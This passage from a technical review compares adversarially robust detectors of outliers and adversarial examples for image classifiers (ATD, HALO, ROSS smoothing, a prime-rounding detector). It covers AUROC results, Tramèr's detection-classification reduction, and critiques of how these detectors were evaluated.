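| Ordinary feature extractor | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.147 | 0.029 |
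| Robust extractor, discriminator trained without attacks | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.511 |
| Pixels instead of features (two versions) | 0.916–0.923 | 0.776–0.789 | 0.758–0.771 | 0.546–0.560 |

With an ordinary extractor, the AUROC under attack on both sides falls to 0.029, because a small change to the image moves the features so far that no discriminator that uses them can help. With a robust extractor, even a discriminator that never trained on attacks reaches 0.511, compared with 0.266 for OpenGAN on ordinary features. The two pixel versions, one trained with attacks on the generated images and one without, performed almost the same.

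Switching to the stronger AutoAttack lowered ATD's AUROC only from 0.693 to 0.688, and attacks made for other detectors lowered it far less than attacks made for ATD. If inlier and outlier scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.943 would mean catching about 72% of outliers at a 5% false positive rate, and 0.693 would mean catching about 18%. The 0.693 is an average over datasets, ranging from 0.937 for photographs of flowers to 0.470 for Tiny ImageNet. It excludes CIFAR-100, which most resembles the training data and had an AUROC of 0.380.

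ATD detects unfamiliar objects and is not suited to catching adversarial examples. The first term of its objective trains the discriminator to accept legitimate images after an attack has altered them, whereas asymmetrical training teaches a cat detector to reject an altered image of a dog. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the classifier instead of the detector, the classifier's accuracy fell to 62%, but the detector still separated the attacked images from outliers with an AUROC of 0.918. Because the detector is trained to treat a slightly altered photograph of a ship as a ship, the classifier has to label such an image correctly without its help.

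### The re-test, and a rival without a GAN

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) re-tested ATD against several other methods under common rules. All of them trained with CIFAR-10 as legitimate data, and those that use real outliers trained on the same outlier set. ATD's published version used an extractor trained on 500,000 additional images with automatically assigned labels. The main comparison left these images out because the other methods didn't have them, which put ATD at a disadvantage, and a second comparison put them back. The table gives AUROCs with both legitimate images and outliers attacked at 8/255. The first column is for a classifier with ordinary adversarial training and no outliers, scored by how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes.

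| Outliers | Robust classifier alone | ATD | HALO | ATD, extra data | HALO, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.489 | 0.447 | 0.494 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.492 | 0.406 | 0.574 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.518 | 0.376 | 0.619 | 0.542 | 0.646 |
| Textures | 0.481 | 0.460 | 0.706 | 0.559 | 0.727 |
| Places365 | 0.492 | 0.388 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.532 |
| MNIST | 0.336 | 0.955 | 0.771 | 0.959 | 0.694 |

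Without the extra data, ATD did worse than the plain robust classifier on every set except MNIST. With the extra data, it improved by about 0.10 to 0.17 on the other five sets, so a good part of its published robustness came from the extractor's training data. When both methods use extra data, ATD averages 0.591 over all six sets and HALO averages 0.608, but these averages are nearly level only because of MNIST.

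Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that unstable GAN-style training produces a detector overfitted to the simple MNIST dataset. But ATD did not train on MNIST, so it can't have overfitted to it in the usual sense. The pattern also recurs with different training outliers and with or without the extra data, which would be unexpected if unstable training were the cause.

The robust features are a more likely cause. In the tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues with CIFAR-100 as legitimate data, one detector used no GAN and only measured distances in a robust classifier's features. When both the legitimate images and the outliers were attacked, its AUROC was 0.943 with MNIST as the outliers and at most 0.429 with any other set. Handwritten digits are apparently so far from photographs in these features that a small attack can't move one close to the other. Whatever the cause, a high average that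 includes MNIST is weak evidence that a detector works on photographs.

HALO itself has no generator and no discriminator. It trains a single classifier $f$ and uses the evenness of its output probabilities as the detection signal, since an unfamiliar image should leave the classifier undecided. For each legitimate image with label $y$ it minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde x),\tilde y),$$

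and for each real outlier

$$\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,\mathcal{U})+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here CE is cross-entropy and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class equal probability. The $\beta$ terms keep the output stable under attack, so the classifier's output should stay confident for a legitimate image and close to uniform for an outlier.

The term with $\gamma$ addresses a side effect of adversarial training, which tends to push decision boundaries further from the data than the budget requires and so lowers accuracy on clean images. The "helper" image $\tilde x$ is twice as far from the original as the attacked image, and its label $\tilde y$ comes from an ordinary classifier. By training on this helper, the network learns that the class may change beyond the budget.

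The outlier terms contribute most to HALO's score. In an ablation over the six datasets with both sides attacked, full HALO averaged 0.604, HALO without the helper term averaged 0.588, and the same classifier without the outlier terms averaged 0.437.

A two-dimensional experiment shows why training needs attacks on both legitimate data and outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues placed two legitimate classes and two groups of outliers far enough apart that a perfect robust detector exists. When they trained with attacks on the legitimate points alone, attacked outliers could still evade detection. When they trained with attacks on the outliers alone, attacked legitimate points could still be flagged as outliers. Only training with attacks on both produced boundaries that withstood both kinds of attack. In a similar experiment with ATD, the outliers lay closer to the data, and improving robustness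 to one kind of attack partly reduced robustness to the other.

Detectors still fail under attack on larger problems. With CIFAR-100 as legitimate data, no method in the comparison had an AUROC above 0.5 when both legitimate inputs and outliers were attacked, and HALO's scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.34. Results were better on a narrower problem, with German traffic signs as legitimate data and textures as outliers, where HALO reached 0.943 under the same attack and ATD reached 0.810. Adversarial training may therefore work better for legitimate inputs this uniform than the CIFAR results suggest.

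### Smoothing the score

Adversarial training means training a new network. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid this with ROSS, which wraps an existing detector. It makes 25 copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each, and scores them all. The median of these scores, $S_{\text{med}}$, is harder to shift than a single score. The spread $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the scores from their median, tends to be larger for outliers. ROSS combines the two:

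$$S = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right).$$

The constant $S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of clean inputs exceed, and $\lambda = 0.05$. The stability bonus applies only to inputs whose median score is above $S_{95}$, because some outliers have stable but low scores. A detector with its threshold at $S_{95}$ would make the same decisions without the bonus, because the bonus can only change the order of inputs that have already passed.

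The table gives AUROCs at 8/255, averaged over standard outlier datasets. Its rows use two base scores, the classifier's highest class probability and the input's estimated distance from the classifier's decision boundaries.

| Legitimate data and base score | Attack lowers scores, without ROSS | With ROSS | Attack raises scores, without ROSS | With ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class probability | 0.279 | 0.523 | 0.038 | 0.527 |
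| CIFAR-10, boundary distance | 0.355 | 0.591 | 0.179 | 0.588 |
| CIFAR-100, class probability | 0.185 | 0.380 | 0.057 | 0.375 |
| CIFAR-100, boundary distance | 0.110 | 0.426 | 0.110 | 0.447 |

The gains are large, but the resulting scores are still close to chance on CIFAR-10 and below chance on CIFAR-100. HALO averaged 0.778 and 0.796 on the same six outlier sets as the CIFAR-10 rows, with one side attacked at the same budget. The attacks on ROSS in this table also followed the gradient of the base score, without the noise. An attacker who averaged the gradient over noisy copies would probably do better, so the ROSS figures are upper limits.

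*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound on how far an attack can move a smoothed median. If the attack has length $r$ (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the new median can't exceed the $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile of the original noisy scores, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. At $r = \sigma = 0.1$ that is the 84th percentile, which is a useful limit. But an attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has length 1.74. With the same noise, $r/\sigma$ is about 17, so the bound is at the very top of the distribution and rules out nothing. Adding enough noise to make the bound informative would destroy the image.

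The same wrapper would fit a discriminator's logit, but it needs 25 forward passes per input. It suits a builder who can't retrain and expects small perturbations. With perturbations of 2/255, ROSS with the boundary-distance score kept an AUROC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 in both directions.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Detecting an adversarial input does not require recovering its correct label. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that this advantage over classification is at most a factor of two in the attacker's budget.

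Suppose a classifier and its detector together are robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$. That means they accept $x$ and label it correctly, and for every altered version within $\epsilon$ they either flag it or label it correctly. They can then serve as a classifier that resists attacks of size $\epsilon/2$:

1. Take an input $u$ that an attacker has moved at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$.
2. Search all points within $\epsilon/2$ of $u$ for one that the detector accepts.
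3. Output the label of that point.

The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $u$ and the detector accepts it. Any accepted point it finds is within $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ of $x$, so that point must have the right label. No one could run such a search over thousands of pixel values, but the classifier exists, and it needs no more training data than the detector.

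A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can also be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within $\epsilon/2$ of it. A clean image passes this test. If an attacker moves the image by $\epsilon$, the midpoint between the original and the altered image is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the altered image can pass only if its label is also correct.

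MNIST illustrates the factor of two. At a budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust, but a detector can reject the grey images. The detectors that Yin and colleagues trained at this budget had AUROCs of at least 0.977. The reduction would turn a detector robust at 0.5 into a classifier robust only at 0.25, and such a classifier can exist.

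Readers can use the reduction to check large claims quickly. They start with 100% and subtract the percentages of clean images that the classifier gets wrong, clean images that the detector flags, and images whose attacked versions fool the classifier and evade the detector. The remainder is a lower bound on the accuracy of some classifier at half the attack budget. The PixelCNN detector flagged 1% of clean images and missed 0.3% of ordinary PGD attacks at 8/255. If it did this well against *every* attack, then pairing it with a 92% accurate classifier would imply a classifier with about 91% accuracy at 4/255. By comparison, HALO's classifier gets 84% on clean images. A claim that the detector worked this well against every attack would have been suspect even before an adaptive attack reduced detection to zero. Tramèr applied the check to published detectors and found that most implied classifiers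 far more robust than any known at the time.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a reported result is correct. The generative classifier's original 55% implied an unremarkable result at 4/255 but was still 18 points too high. The reduction also doesn't apply to detectors of unfamiliar objects, such as ATD and HALO. When an attacker can alter both legitimate images and outliers, telling them apart is already a two-class robust classification problem at the full attack budget.

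### A detector with proofs and a secret

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, claim guarantees about when detection must succeed. Their detector compares an image's neighbours in the classifier's feature space with its neighbours among prime-rounded images. To make a prime-rounded image, the detector scales each pixel value up to a whole number, then rounds it down or up to a neighbouring prime according to a secret bit for that pixel. A small attack should change the image's neighbours in feature space but hardly affect its neighbours among the prime-rounded images. Six numbers measure this mismatch, three for the nearest neighbours and three for a fixed set of cluster centres, and a support vector machine uses them to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

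Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the detector correctly classified 97.9% of images as clean or attacked. Its accuracy was at least 95% for twelve of thirteen kinds of alteration and 85.7% for the other, blurring. Against attackers who tried to reduce the mismatch, its accuracy was between 84% and 90% on three datasets.

The proofs establish less than the title suggests. The main theorem gives a lower bound on the gap between clean and attacked images, but that bound may be zero, and the result on error rates assumes that the gap is positive. The leading term in the gap grows with the size of the change, whether or not the change fools the classifier, so the theory gives no reason to expect the detector to accept harmless noise. The proofs also cover only the three nearest-neighbour measurements. In an ablation over four attacks, a detector using these alone classified between 62.5% and 76.2%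 of images correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

The secret bits hide very little. Kaul and colleagues illustrate their method with pixel values scaled to four digits. Neighbouring primes below 10,000 are at most 36 apart, so rounding to a neighbouring prime moves a pixel by less than 0.0036, which is smaller than one grey level (0.0039). An attacker who ignored the rounding would therefore compute nearly the same distances between images as the detector. In effect, the method is a reasonable but non-cryptographic comparison of an image's neighbours in pixel space with its neighbours in feature space.

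If the underlying classifier is about 95% accurate on clean images, the reduction means that 97.9% detection accuracy against every possible attack would imply a classifier with roughly 90% accuracy at half the perturbation budget. Detection accuracy fell to 84–90% under adaptive attack, so the 97.9% figure does not hold against every attack. The adaptive attackers knew the design but not the bits, so an evaluator should repeat the test with the bits known, and again with an attack that uses the unrounded image in place of the bits.
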